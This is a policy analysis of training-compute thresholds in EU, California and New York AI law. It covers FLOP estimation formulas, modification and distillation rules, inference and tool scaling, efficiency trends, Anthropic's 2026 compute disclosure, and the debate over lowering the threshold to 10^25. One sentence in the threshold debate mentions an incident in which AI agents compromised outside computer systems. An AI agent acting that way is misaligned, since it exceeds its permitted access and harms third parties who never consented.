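Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula would give 6 × 10^25, which is 18 times as much and well above the European threshold. It is easy to make this mistake when reading the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how to apply the EU's AI Act. They define P as the total number of parameters, but they offer the formula only for "dense" models, in which every parameter is used for every token. A drafter who copies the formula into another rule needs to copy that condition too, or specify active parameters, as *UberWeb* does for mixture-of-experts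 models.

### Counting from the hardware

The second formula is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U is the utilisation, or the share of that peak that the chips actually achieved. Utilisation is always well below 100 per cent in a large training run, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

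Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips. During the main part of the run, each chip performed about 400 trillion operations per second, or 41 per cent of its peak. At that rate, the cluster would need to run without interruption for about 67 days to reach Meta's total of 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Anyone who knew the number of chips, the time and the utilisation could therefore have calculated that total without any information about the model.

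Epoch AI used the two formulas together to check DeepSeek's account of V3, which many people suspected of understating the cost. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining on 2,048 H800 chips. Taking the peak speed of an H800 as 1.5 × 10^15 operations per second, Epoch calculated that the hardware and model formulas would give the same total if utilisation was about 23 per cent. That is low but believable for a mixture-of-experts model, because its experts sit on different chips that have to keep exchanging data. Epoch concluded that the reported cost was plausible and, if anything, a little high for a model of this design.

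The comparison makes a false figure harder to sustain, because the number of chips, the running time, the parameters and the tokens all have to be consistent. It is not proof that a company is telling the truth, since a company could invent a consistent set of numbers. If the model is open-weight, outsiders can also check the number of parameters.

### Why outside estimates vary

Outsiders have to assume **utilisation** more often than any other input, because few developers publish it. Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 of the models in its database. It gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large training runs, but assumed 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining and 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning in a study of companies' computing costs. An outsider who knew DeepSeek's chip-hours but not the details of its model, and who assumed 30 to 50 per cent, would have put V3 at between 4.3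 × 10^24 and 7.2 × 10^24, and the upper figure is more than double the correct one.

**The number format** affects how fast a chip runs. Software can store each number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and using fewer bits makes calculations faster but less precise. Recent chips typically do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The first formula doesn't depend on the format, but an outsider who has only the chip-hours must know the format to choose the peak speed. Epoch notes that researchers often have to guess it. The Commission tells developers to count every operation equally, whatever the format, so a company that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training can reach a threshold in about half the chip-time.

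Both formulas are hard to use because most leading companies publish neither the size of their models nor the amount of training data. The forum commenter Vladimir Nesov had estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations each, assuming 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter. Then in December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Nesov revised the guess to 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, with a different number format and lower utilisation. With the new assumptions, the formula gives about 7 × 10^25 operations.

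Nesov estimates carefully and also used prices and chip supplies as evidence, yet the first estimate was three times the American threshold and the second was below it. Nobody outside the company could have shown which was right. Companies choose when to make such corrections. In early 2025 Anthropic told a writer quoted by Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model either.

The compute used for reinforcement learning is even harder to estimate. The model writes many answers to each question, software scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. The number of tokens depends on how many answers the model writes and how long they are, and developers rarely report either. Epoch tried to estimate the compute for the first round of reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. It assumed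 8,000 training steps, each with 1,024 questions, 64 answers per question and 4,000 tokens per answer, or about 2 trillion tokens in all. At eight operations per active parameter for each token (the usual six, plus two for attention), the total was 6.1 × 10^23 operations, nearly a fifth of the compute used to pretrain V3.

Epoch had taken the numbers of questions and answers from an earlier DeepSeek paper and warned that its estimate might be twice too high, but the error was larger. The online summary *DeepSeek R1* lists 101,000 chip-hours for that first round and 147,000 for all the work on R1. At $2 an hour, all the work would cost about $294,000, whereas Epoch had estimated about $1 million. Even at the peak speed that Epoch assumed for an H800, 101,000 chip-hours allow only 5.5 × 10^23 operations. If utilisation was about the same as in pretraining, the true figure was nearer 1.2 × 10^23,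 so an expert estimate for one of the best-documented models in the field was about five times too high.

### Which operations the rules count

California's SB 53 counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run, or pretraining. Counting pretraining alone would now miss much of what makes a model capable. But the total still gives every operation equal weight, even though some improve performance far more than others. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* estimates that the reasoning training for one version of OpenAI's o1 took less than 10 per cent of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, and that each operation of it improved performance far more than an extra operation of pretraining would have. The total therefore understates the effect of reasoning training. Epoch also found that compute for reasoning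 training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, against four to five times a year for pretraining, so it could soon make up most of the total in frontier models.

The European rules are more detailed. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used in training, and the Commission tells developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Its guidelines give examples of what to include and what to leave out.

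| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| All training that changes the model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Testing the model, including attempts to make it misbehave |
| Generating training data that is not public, including the samples thrown away | Generating data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing model whose weights the developer merges in or starts from | Training the teacher model used in distillation |
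| | Training separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning |
| | Experiments that only teach the researchers something, and failed attempts to generate data |

The second row can add a lot to the count. If a developer generates 100 worked solutions and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, because it had to generate them all to find those 10. Excluding public data is a practical choice, because a developer who collects text from the internet often cannot tell which pages an AI wrote.

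A developer must estimate its compute before the main pretraining run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining its method. It can use either formula, or another one, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. This margin means the rule cannot reliably sort models close to the threshold, since a developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 in good faith may actually use 1.04 × 10^25. The developer must also keep track of its compute afterwards, because further training could take the model over the threshold after release.

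The Commission did not want every business that fine-tunes an open-weight model to be responsible for it, so it set a **one-third rule**. A company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the modification alone would have to use more compute than the threshold for a whole new model.

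If the modifier does not know the original total and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. A company that modifies a systemic-risk model and meets the test takes on the full systemic-risk duties for its version, because the Commission presumes that this version also has high-impact capabilities.

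The European Commission used a fraction to avoid penalising people who work on small models. Training on the same amount of extra data takes more operations in a large model than in a small one, so a fixed number of operations would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. The Commission admitted that few modifications would meet the test at first. Its *General FAQ* presents this as an advantage, since most fine-tuning brings no new duties.

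Compute is a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 using about 5 per cent of the chip-hours it had taken to train V3, and R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on published benchmarks. A separate company doing the same work on V3's public weights would have been far below the Commission's one-third threshold. That threshold is only an indicator of whether a modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so a regulator could argue that a case like R1 qualifies anyway, but the company would have had little reason to expect it.

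When it was signed in December 2025, New York's **RAISE Act** also covered models that developers made from frontier models by "knowledge distillation". According to the National Law Review, this meant using the larger model or its output to train a smaller one of similar ability. Alston & Bird adds that the clause applied only if the computing for distillation cost more than $5 million. The amendment that the governor signed on 27 March 2026 removed the clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

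The lost clause would have covered less than it might seem. DeepSeek put the total computing cost of training V3 at $5.6 million. V3's post-training, which included distilling reasoning skills from an R1 model, took 5,000 chip-hours and cost about $10,000. The clause's $5 million floor is 500 times that amount. The clause would mainly have applied to large companies that distil their own biggest models into expensive mid-sized ones. Those companies already have duties under the amended law if they have trained a model above the threshold and earn enough revenue.

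### Ability that the total misses

Distillation transfers ability from a teacher model to a student, but the compute that produced the ability is counted only in the teacher's total. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared distillation with large-scale reinforcement learning, which takes more compute, using two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series. DeepSeek trained one copy by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps and fine-tuned the other on answers written by its R1 model. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the copy trained by reinforcement learning solved 47.0 per cent of the problems and the distilled copy solved 72.6 per cent. On a set of programming problems, the scores were 40.2 and 57.2 per cent.

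DeepSeek had about 800,000 training samples for this purpose. If they averaged 8,000 tokens each, as Epoch assumed, training a 32-billion-parameter model on them twice would take about 2.5 × 10^21 operations, less than a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. Under the Commission's rules, a developer would also have to count the compute the teacher used to write the samples, unless the samples were public. With R1 as the teacher, this would add roughly 10^21 operations, and more if the developer discarded many answers. The more than 3 × 10^24 operations used to train the teacher would not count. When the teacher belongs to a competitor, the student's developer may not know how large it is.

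If a clause simply added the teacher's compute to the student's, a tiny model that learned to summarise emails from the outputs of a 10^26 model would count as a frontier model. A workable clause also needs a minimum for the student. The RAISE Act's minimum was a sum of money, but because distillation is so cheap, a minimum level of ability would work better. Students could arguably be left out altogether, since a student is usually weaker than its teacher at the skills it copies, and a regulator who has examined the teacher already has a rough upper limit for the student. But this doesn't help if nobody examined the teacher, or if the teacher's safeguards did not carry over to the student.

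**Inference compute** adds ability after training. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it often does better if it can write more of them. To test this, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, fine-tuned another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. They then kept the parameters fixed and changed only the length of the reasoning. When the model was about to stop, their software could make it continue by adding the word "Wait", which often led it to recheck its work and correct a mistake.

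The score on the 2024 AIME rose from 50 to 57 per cent. That is only two more correct answers on a 30-problem test, and the gain levelled off after the researchers had extended the reasoning about six times. But the training compute was the same at both scores, so both fall on the same side of any threshold based on training compute.

Reasoning also takes very little compute compared with training. Based on Epoch's figures, 10,000 tokens of reasoning by DeepSeek-V3 would take about 1.5 × 10^15 operations, or one two-billionth of its pretraining. A user with one important problem can therefore let the model reason for a very long time, or run it thousands of times and keep the best answer. The Center for Data Innovation argues that training compute is a poor measure for reasoning models because they use so much of their compute to answer queries, and that models with identical capabilities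 may end up under different rules.

**Tools and agent systems** add ability through ordinary software. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, with programs that let it search files, edit code, run tests or pass work to copies of itself. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues measured how much this software can matter. They started with a simple coding agent built on an existing language model. The agent proposed changes to its own program, and the researchers' system tested each new version on programming tasks and kept those that worked as starting points for further changes. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in public software projects, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. In a separate run on a benchmark covering several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

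Nobody retrained the language model. The improvements came from better tools for editing files, better handling of long tasks, and a step in which the agent generated several solutions and reviewed them. Because the system chose between versions by their scores on tasks from the same benchmarks, the final figures probably overstate how much better the agent would be on unfamiliar work. The original agent was also very basic, which left a lot of room for improvement. Still, the score more than doubled without any training, which is a larger gain than many new models achieve.

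The Commission's guidelines partly account for this. They advise a developer who wants to show that its model lacks high-impact capabilities to describe the tools it expects the model to use and how much text the model can handle. But a developer makes this argument only when its model has passed the compute threshold. For a model below the threshold, the question would come up only if the Commission considered designating it.

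A legislature could write a clause for distillation, because the developer of the student model knows during training that it is using another model's outputs. It cannot do the same for inference compute and tools, because a customer may build a better agent a year after release, which no figure from before training could account for. The only remedy is to test the finished model with long reasoning and good tools, and to repeat the tests as the tools improve.

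### Why regulators still use the count

Training compute is still the easiest useful figure to get before a model is trained, since a developer can calculate it from the planned number of parameters and tokens alone. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) adds that compute tracks cost, so a high threshold mainly affects the companies with the most resources. The Commission chose compute for similar reasons. It called the measure an imperfect proxy, but preferred a single number that combines model size and data over separate limits on each.

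Outsiders can also partly verify the figure. *Training Compute Thresholds* points out that a company that rents out computing power can confirm how much a customer used without learning anything about the customer's model. The company would know the number of chips, their peak speed and the length of the rental, so it could calculate a maximum even if it did not know the utilisation. On Meta's figures, 16,384 H100 chips running for 67 days could not have reached 10^26 operations even at full speed, so Llama 3.1 405B was below the American threshold. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would have needed nearly 70 per cent utilisation, well above the usual range, to reach 10^25 operations in the 55 days of V3's pretraining.

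This kind of check works best against a developer that rents all its chips from one company. Many of the largest developers have their own data centres, and others can divide the work between several suppliers. A supplier may not be able to tell whether a customer was training a model or running one for its users. A regulator could deal with most of these problems by requiring developers to keep records of each training run and inspecting those records, which would be far less work than evaluating the model.

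*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises legislatures to allow for replacing the measure as well as changing the number. Compute remains the best evidence for deciding which models should be subject to duties that begin before a model is finished. Once a model is finished, examiners can measure what it does with long reasoning and good tools, so a low training total is a weak reason not to examine it.

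## Setting a compute threshold as training becomes more efficient

California, New York and Illinois all set their training compute threshold at 10^26 operations, a figure that dates from 2023. The largest training runs have grown since then, so more models exceed the threshold. Developers have also learned to get more capability from each operation, so a model can be among the best in the world and still fall below it.

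### Where 10^26 came from

The threshold of 10^26 operations began as an example in the July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used it only as a stopgap, and the states took it from the order. The Center for Data Innovation sees no strong technical basis for the resulting definitions. Nobody had shown that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations rather than at a third or three times as many.

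The figure did have a practical logic, because it was the first power of ten above the compute used to train any model on the market. A rule set there placed no duties on existing products and would apply only to the next generation of models, which nobody had tested, and to the few companies rich enough to train them. But as chips get cheaper and training methods improve, a fixed threshold can no longer be used to distinguish the newest models and the richest companies from the rest.

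### Why more models exceed the threshold each year

In February 2025, fifteen months after the order, xAI released Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) then projected a median scenario in which the total number of notable models above 10^26 reaches 10 by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. A model is notable if it sets a new standard of performance, has many citations or users, costs a great deal to train or has historical importance.

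Epoch first projects the compute used in each year's largest training run by multiplying the money invested in the computing cluster, the operations per second each dollar buys, and the length of the run. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. Epoch then estimates the distribution of other models below the largest, using the pattern from 2010 to 2024, when a few models were near the top and many were far below it. Finally, it projects how many notable models developers will release each year, draws that many at random from the distribution, and counts those above the threshold.

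The number of models above the threshold rises quickly because the whole distribution of training compute moves up while the threshold stays fixed. Epoch expects 10^26 operations to go from the most used to train any model in 2025 to roughly the average for a notable model in 2030. Raising the threshold would help only temporarily, since in the median scenario models above 10^27 operations appear about a year later than those above 10^26 and number more than 100 by 2030.

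| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute, 2030 | Total above 10^26 by 2027 | Total above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | about 80 | 528 |

Spending differs widely between the scenarios, but the total grows six- to eightfold in each between 2027 and 2030. Epoch also checked whether the world could supply the electricity. Its first draft required too much, so it lowered its figure for the cost of the largest median cluster from about $300 billion to $200 billion. The revised version still requires about 50 gigawatts for training in 2030, roughly half of what Epoch expected all AI data centres to have by then.

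A regulator's workload depends on what the law requires. The totals are cumulative, so the median scenario adds about 20 models in 2026 and 50 in 2027. A state office could read 50 safety documents a year but could not send specialists to examine 50 models. Epoch also counts each base model once, however many versions the developer makes from it. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 count as one, although only R1 matched the best reasoning models. If a regulator has to assess each version separately, its list will be longer than Epoch's.

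The Center for Data Innovation says that covering too many models imposes a "compliance tax" on developers whose systems pose no catastrophic risk. It cited Epoch's projection in August 2026, when the median forecast was still the standard figure. The clearest evidence against that forecast came in December, when Anthropic disclosed that outsiders had overestimated the compute behind its models.

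Epoch AI has to estimate compute for developers that don't publish it. To find models trained with more than 10^25 operations, it looked for benchmark scores at least as good as those of the weakest models known to have used that much, such as the original GPT-4. This is a sensible way to find candidates, but an unusually efficient developer can reach the same scores with less compute. If analysts have been placing Claude models above 10^26 operations when they belong below it, the true number of models above that threshold at the start of 2027 is probably under 30. How far under depends on how much compute the other large developers use, which they usually keep secret.

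Anthropic's disclosure also weakens the case for equating the largest training runs with the best models. If the largest run was 10^26 operations in February 2025 and grew 4.6-fold a year, it would have reached about 1.6 × 10^27 by December 2026. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than a sixteenth of that. Epoch had warned that its method did not model improvements in algorithms. Its projection is still useful for estimating how quickly models will accumulate above a fixed threshold if the largest runs keep growing at the old rate, but not for estimating how many highly capable models there will be.

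### How capable models fall below it

Training becomes more efficient when developers find better model designs, better data and better ways of adjusting the parameters. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the compute needed to reach a given ability after t years is

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

where C₀ is the compute needed at the start. The time it takes for the requirement to fall tenfold is 1 / log₁₀(g) years. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the requirement falls tenfold in 1.29 years, or about 15 months. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in early 2028 and 10^24 in the middle of 2029.

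The result depends heavily on g, and estimates of g vary. In May 2025, Epoch AI estimated g at 1.8 to 5.3. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) mentions rumours of tenfold gains at AI companies. The last column below applies each rate from October 2023, when the executive order was signed, to December 2026.

| Efficiency gain per year | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed in December 2026 to match a 10^26 model of October 2023 |
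|---|---|---|
| 1.8 (Epoch AI, low) | 47 months | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 5.3 (Epoch AI, high) | 17 months | 5.7 × 10^23 |
| 6 (Ho and colleagues) | 15 months | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 10 (rumoured) | 12 months | 7.9 × 10^22 |

Even at the slowest rate, a developer could now match the 2023 standard with about a sixth of the compute. At the sixfold rate, the compute needed has fallen by a factor of about eight since Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

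By the same arithmetic, at a sixfold rate, a model trained in December 2026 with just under 10^26 operations would be as good as one that would have needed about 2.6 × 10^28 operations with the methods of October 2023. The drafters of the executive order meant to exempt the models of their own day, but the unchanged threshold in the law now also exempts models that they would have expected only from a training run hundreds of times larger than any they had seen.

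These calculations assume that every developer benefits equally from a new method, which is often untrue. Davidson explains that many improvements do little in small training runs and more in large ones. In his example, which uses made-up numbers, the mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A large company near the legal threshold would get nearly all of that gain and could drop below it. A university group with a thousandth of the compute would get much less. The table's figures near 10^23 are the least reliable, because they assume that gains measured on large runs carry over to much smaller ones.

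The measured rate of efficiency gains also depends on the scale of the training runs being compared. Davidson imagines a company that trains its best model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to produce the 2026 model, a gain of about 3.3 times. But if the company ran its 2026 methods at the 2025 scale, it might find that the old methods would have needed only 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match the result, a gain of 2.5 times. At 3.3 times a year, the compute requirement would fall tenfold in 23 months, and at 2.5 times a year it would take 30 months. A regulator deciding how often to review a threshold should ask which calculation produced the rate, since the second better describes a developer whose training runs are not getting bigger.

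Training efficiency may also have begun to improve faster during 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for how well 13 models predicted text from the company's own code after pretraining. The error measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A company can also lower the error by using more compute, so the measure reflects efficiency only indirectly. Scores on tests of ability did not speed up as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Still, a legislature that scheduled its reviews using a rate measured before 2026 could be underestimating how fast efficiency is improving.

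### Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026). Some of those models had advanced the frontier of AI capability. In many cases the total was well below 10^26, and public estimates had typically been too high.

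Kaplan attributed the recent growth in ability more to better algorithms than to extra compute. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, he added that a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations, even if it did not limit the speed of its own research. This claim goes further than the disclosure, because Anthropic's strongest models may have needed more than that. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

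Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed the same information in a post that day. He said that publishing it hurt Anthropic competitively but that the subject had become too important for secrecy, IT之家 reports. He later clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to backslashN, who started a forum discussion of the news. That means the models did not stay under 10^26 only because Anthropic had left out the later stages of training.

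Anthropic did not publish a total for each model or name the models that had used more than 10^26 operations. "Most" refers to the number of models, and the company's 2026 releases included smaller ones such as Haiku 5.5 as well as its largest. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov guessed that the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, were above that threshold, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, were below it. If he is right, the most capable Claude models on sale in December 2026 do count as frontier models in California. But these are an outsider's guesses, and he had just lowered an earlier estimate for the Opus 4 models by a factor of about four.

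The missing totals determine how the law applies to these models. Under SB 53, a single model trained with more than 10^26 operations makes a company a frontier developer, so Anthropic has a frontier developer's duties if any of the Mythos or Fable models exceeded that threshold. Its models below the threshold are still not frontier models under the law, even those that were the best in the world when they came out. The EU presumes that any of these models trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, but outsiders can't tell which models that covers without the totals.

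A developer can spend heavily on computing even if its individual training runs are small. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A run of 10^26 operations would cost about $100 million at 2023 prices, or about 1 per cent of that quarter's spending, and chips have become cheaper since. Much of the rest pays for serving customers, running experiments and generating training data. A threshold based on a single run therefore covers a shrinking share of a leading developer's computing, whereas a rule based on total spending would easily cover Anthropic.

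The disclosure also affects proposals for international agreements. BackslashN worried about a scheme known as Plan A, which would make new training methods public on the assumption that inspectors could watch every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model needs fewer than 10^26 operations, many more clusters are large enough, and a secret project is easier to hide. Nesov replied that the threshold should depend on the compute needed for dangerous abilities. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and methods have since become three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 to match it. His reply is sound for today, but by his own figures the compute needed to match Fable 5.0 fell by two-thirds within a year, which reduces the safety margin.

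### Whether to lower the threshold to 10^25

Anthropic has favoured a lower threshold since before the disclosure. When it supported SB 53 in 2025, it described 10^26 operations as a starting point, and in June 2026 it began recommending 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish argued that a rule relying on 10^26 alone could miss capable models and had already failed to cover the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents compromised outside computer systems. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believed Anthropic trained its models more efficiently, though he acknowledged that the company could not see its rivals' figures.

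In an October 2026 post, David Sacks, an investor whom President Trump had appointed as an adviser on AI, attacked a draft federal bill based on the 10^25 figure. He said that Anthropic had written the bill and that it was circulating in Congress. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

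California's legislature took up the lower figure on 7 December, three days after Anthropic's disclosure. AB 1, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill to strengthen SB 53, would lower the model threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, according to Mowshowitz. It would also change the test for a large developer. SB 53 uses annual revenue above $500 million, whereas her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) describes a test of more than $100 million a year spent on frontier research and development. Frontier developers of any size could have to report a critical safety incident within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

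Besides Anthropic, the bill's supporters include California's attorney general, who is a formal co-sponsor. Mowshowitz also lists researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who welcomed it in a personal capacity. Congress could still undo the change. The draft Great American AI Act keeps the threshold at 10^26, and Newsweek notes that the act could conflict with some of California's new proposals.

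Sacks is right that start-ups can afford a run of 10^25 operations. At the 2023 price it would cost about $10 million. Epoch expected the computing power that a dollar buys to grow about 1.3-fold a year, which would cut the cost to about $4 million by the end of 2026. DeepSeek's reported costs for V3 imply about $17 million. These figures exclude salaries, data and failed experiments, but a well-funded start-up could pay any of these amounts. The number of models above 10^25 operations will also grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) models how releases are distributed across levels of training compute, much as Epoch does, and forecasts between 103 and 306 models above that threshold by the end of 2028. It uses Epoch's data, so the two forecasts are not independent.

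His claim about most of Silicon Valley is much weaker. The forecast of 103 to 306 models implies fewer companies, since each leading developer releases several models a year. Most start-ups build products on other companies' models and never train one from scratch. AB 1 would also reserve its most expensive duties for companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research, at least six times the cost of a single run at the threshold. In late 2026, Anthropic was spending at about 400 times the $100 million rate, although its total includes the cost of serving customers. A start-up that spends $100 million a year on frontier research is much smaller than Anthropic but is not a small business. Because AB 1 tests spending instead of revenue, it would also bring in a company that has raised billions of dollars and sold nothing, which SB 53's revenue test leaves out of the large-developer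 category.

The objection would be far stronger if companies that only fine-tune a model had to count the compute used to train the original. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is above the proposed threshold, and anyone can download and modify it. If adapting such a model for legal work made a start-up a frontier developer, a threshold of 10^25 could cover a large part of the software industry. The European Commission addressed this problem with its one-third rule for modifications. An American law with the lower threshold needs to address it just as clearly.

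Anthropic's proposed tenfold cut in the threshold also has limits. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, the cut makes up for only 15 months of progress. In March 2028, a developer could build with just under 10^25 operations what it can build with just under 10^26 in December 2026. At Epoch's slowest rate, the cut would last until late 2030. Even the lower threshold would have missed some important models, such as DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025.

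Lowering the threshold further would not solve this. To keep it at the ability that 10^26 operations produced in 2023, a legislature using the sixfold rate would now have to set it at about 4 × 10^23. Epoch knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 operations by May 2025, and most of them were far from the frontier. There is also no strong reason to keep the 2023 standard, since people have used models of that ability for years. To cover only the few largest runs, the threshold would instead have to rise about 4.6-fold a year on Epoch's trend. A legislature therefore has to decide whether the threshold should follow a level of ability or the companies spending the most.

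For a law that takes effect in 2027, a threshold of 10^25 operations is easier to defend than 10^26. Models that advanced the frontier in 2026 fell below 10^26. The lower threshold would cover additional companies, but a spending test can exempt most of them from the heaviest duties. The 10^25 threshold will probably need to change within two or three years, or sooner if the faster estimates of efficiency gains are right.

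## Comparing a model with the best available

A capability test keeps working as training gets cheaper. Whoever writes the test has to decide how to measure "best" and how far behind the best a model can be and still count as frontier.

### Allowing a margin of one year

The Frontier Model Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least twelve months. *Frontier AI Auditing* applies the term to any general-purpose AI that is no more than a year behind the best available. Under both rules, the threshold is roughly the best performance of a year ago, so several competing models can be frontier at once. The Forum's 2023 definition had no such margin, because it required a model to exceed everything that already existed. The EU's comparison with "the most advanced" models has no margin either.

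The two rules would classify models differently if, for example, progress stopped for a year. No model would then be a frontier model under the Forum's rule, because the leading model would be part of the comparison group and could not outperform itself. It would still count under the auditing paper's rule, since it would still be the state of the art.

They also differ when a company offers its strongest model only to selected customers, as Anthropic and OpenAI were doing by May 2026. That model may set the state of the art, but the Forum doesn't compare other models with it until it has been in wide use for a year. The Forum's threshold is therefore lower in this case, and more models meet it.

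The twelve months give people time to probe a model before others are compared with it, but that older model may have been safe only because of its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes two ways a developer can clear a new model by comparison. The new model can be broadly weaker than one already judged safe without safeguards, or it can be about as capable as a model that safeguards made safe, as long as the developer gives it similar safeguards. An open-weight model would be hard to clear in the second way, because users can remove its safeguards.

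*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a basic level of outside audit for all frontier AI and, as a near-term goal, a deeper one for the companies closest to the state of the art. Auditors at the deeper level see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them.

### Turning many tests into one score

A single benchmark, or standard set of scored tasks, stops showing which model is best once the leading models all get close to full marks. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate in this way within one to three years. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, using a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams.

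Each model gets an ability, C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score rises as ability increases. Software then finds the combination of abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fits all the results Epoch has collected.

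This links models that have never taken the same test. Suppose, for example, that the slope is 0.1 for both an easy test and a hard one.

- Model P takes only the easy test and scores 50 per cent.
- Model Q takes both, scoring 73 per cent on the easy test and 27 per cent on the hard one.
- Model R takes only the hard test and scores 50 per cent.

By the formula, a score of 73 per cent puts Q 10 points above the easy test's difficulty, and 27 per cent puts it 10 points below the hard test's. The hard test is therefore 20 points harder than the easy one, and R is 20 points more capable than P. This comparison depends entirely on Q, so a mistake in either of Q's results would change the gap between P and R. Epoch's index is much less fragile because it includes many models that took several tests.

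Epoch AI chose the index's scale arbitrarily, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, with no maximum. A gap of a few points can correspond to a large difference in results on a hard test. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 nano, at about 139, solved 8 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, while GPT-5 mini, at about 142, solved 19 per cent.

Epoch may revise these two reference scores as it adds models and benchmarks. A revision could change the meaning of a law that defined frontier models as those scoring above 150, even if no one amended the law. The one-year rules avoid this problem if both models are scored in the same edition of the index, because the rules depend only on which model is ahead.

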